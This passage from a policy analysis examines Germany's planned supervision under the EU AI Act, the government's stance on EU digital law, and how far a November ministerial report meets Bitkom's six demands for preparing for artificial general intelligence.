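The government's bill would make the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, the main supervisor. Existing industry regulators would keep their roles, so the financial regulator BaFin would supervise AI in banking. An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency would handle especially sensitive uses, including some by the police and the courts. Germany would not need a completely new authority, but a company whose product falls into two fields may have to deal with two supervisors.

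The opposition's main concern has been whether the supervisors will be strong enough. The Greens' July motion in the Bundestag calls for strong, independent supervisors, and another motion there asked for transparent supervision with little bureaucracy and enough staff.

The Zentrum therefore has reason to find it odd that the ministries wrote so little about EU law in November. The laws it found missing would help with the government's own aims. The EU could use the Digital Markets Act against the bundling of AI with operating systems and office software that Horstmann complains about. The planned Cloud and AI Development Act could help Europe build the computing capacity that the fallback needs. The AI Act gives Europe influence over American suppliers, and of the three aims of sovereignty, such influence is the hardest to achieve by other means.

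The most likely explanation is that the government sees these laws mostly as a burden it wants to reduce. In *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, a March speech on the implementing bill, Wildberger (2026) told parliament about a young founder from Munich whose AI makes production up to 20 percent more efficient. He said the founder's first customer was an American company because the legal framework there was faster and simpler. One founder's experience is weak evidence about the AI Act, but the story fairly reflects how the minister thinks about regulation. The ministries may also disagree about how far to loosen the rules, which would be hard to settle in a text that all of them have to approve.

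### Preparing for artificial general intelligence

Bitkom's July paper starts from the prospect of a much bigger change than most measures in the November report were designed for. Bitkom thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least match people in nearly all mental abilities, is plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. Its evidence includes a median forecast of early 2033 on the prediction platform Metaculus and measurements by the research organisation METR, which show that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone has doubled about every three months since 2024.

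The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises similar views from over 100 experts, who expect frontier AI to drive one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history. Bitkom estimates that AGI could arrive in the same year the government's targets fall due.

The association makes six demands. The November report goes some way towards four of them:

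| Bitkom's demand | What the ministries agreed | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Much simpler rules for building AI data centres | At most two and a half years from application to operation | Partly; the deadline binds nobody |
| Better conditions for venture capital | Three times as many AI start-ups, with no known measure on capital | No |
| Easier access to data | Data spaces for industry | Partly |
| More federal money and public purchasing of AI | AI in 90 percent of federal agencies, but no funding | Hardly |
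| Training and attracting AI talent | Training, recruitment and easier immigration | Largely, if funding follows |
| More AI expertise in government | Joint backing for the AI security institute | Partly; staff and budget are open |

The ministries did worst on the two demands that are mainly about money. But the table is a little unfair to them, because Bitkom represents more than 2,000 digital companies, and most of its demands would benefit those companies whether or not AGI arrives. Bitkom acknowledges that the measures would be worthwhile even with today's AI. Only the demand for more expertise in government directly addresses the dangers the paper describes so urgently.

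Bitkom welcomed the task force as a first step. Its more important request, separate from the six, was that the task force or a similar body take responsibility for the strategic questions that AGI raises. Someone in government would have to work out, for example, what happens to the social insurance funds if AI replaces much office work within a few years, or what Germany would do if the US government kept the first AGI system for itself. The published summaries of the November report contain no plan for either case. Bitkom asked the government to take first steps before the end of 2026, but the state secretaries' next quarterly meeting may not be until February 2027.
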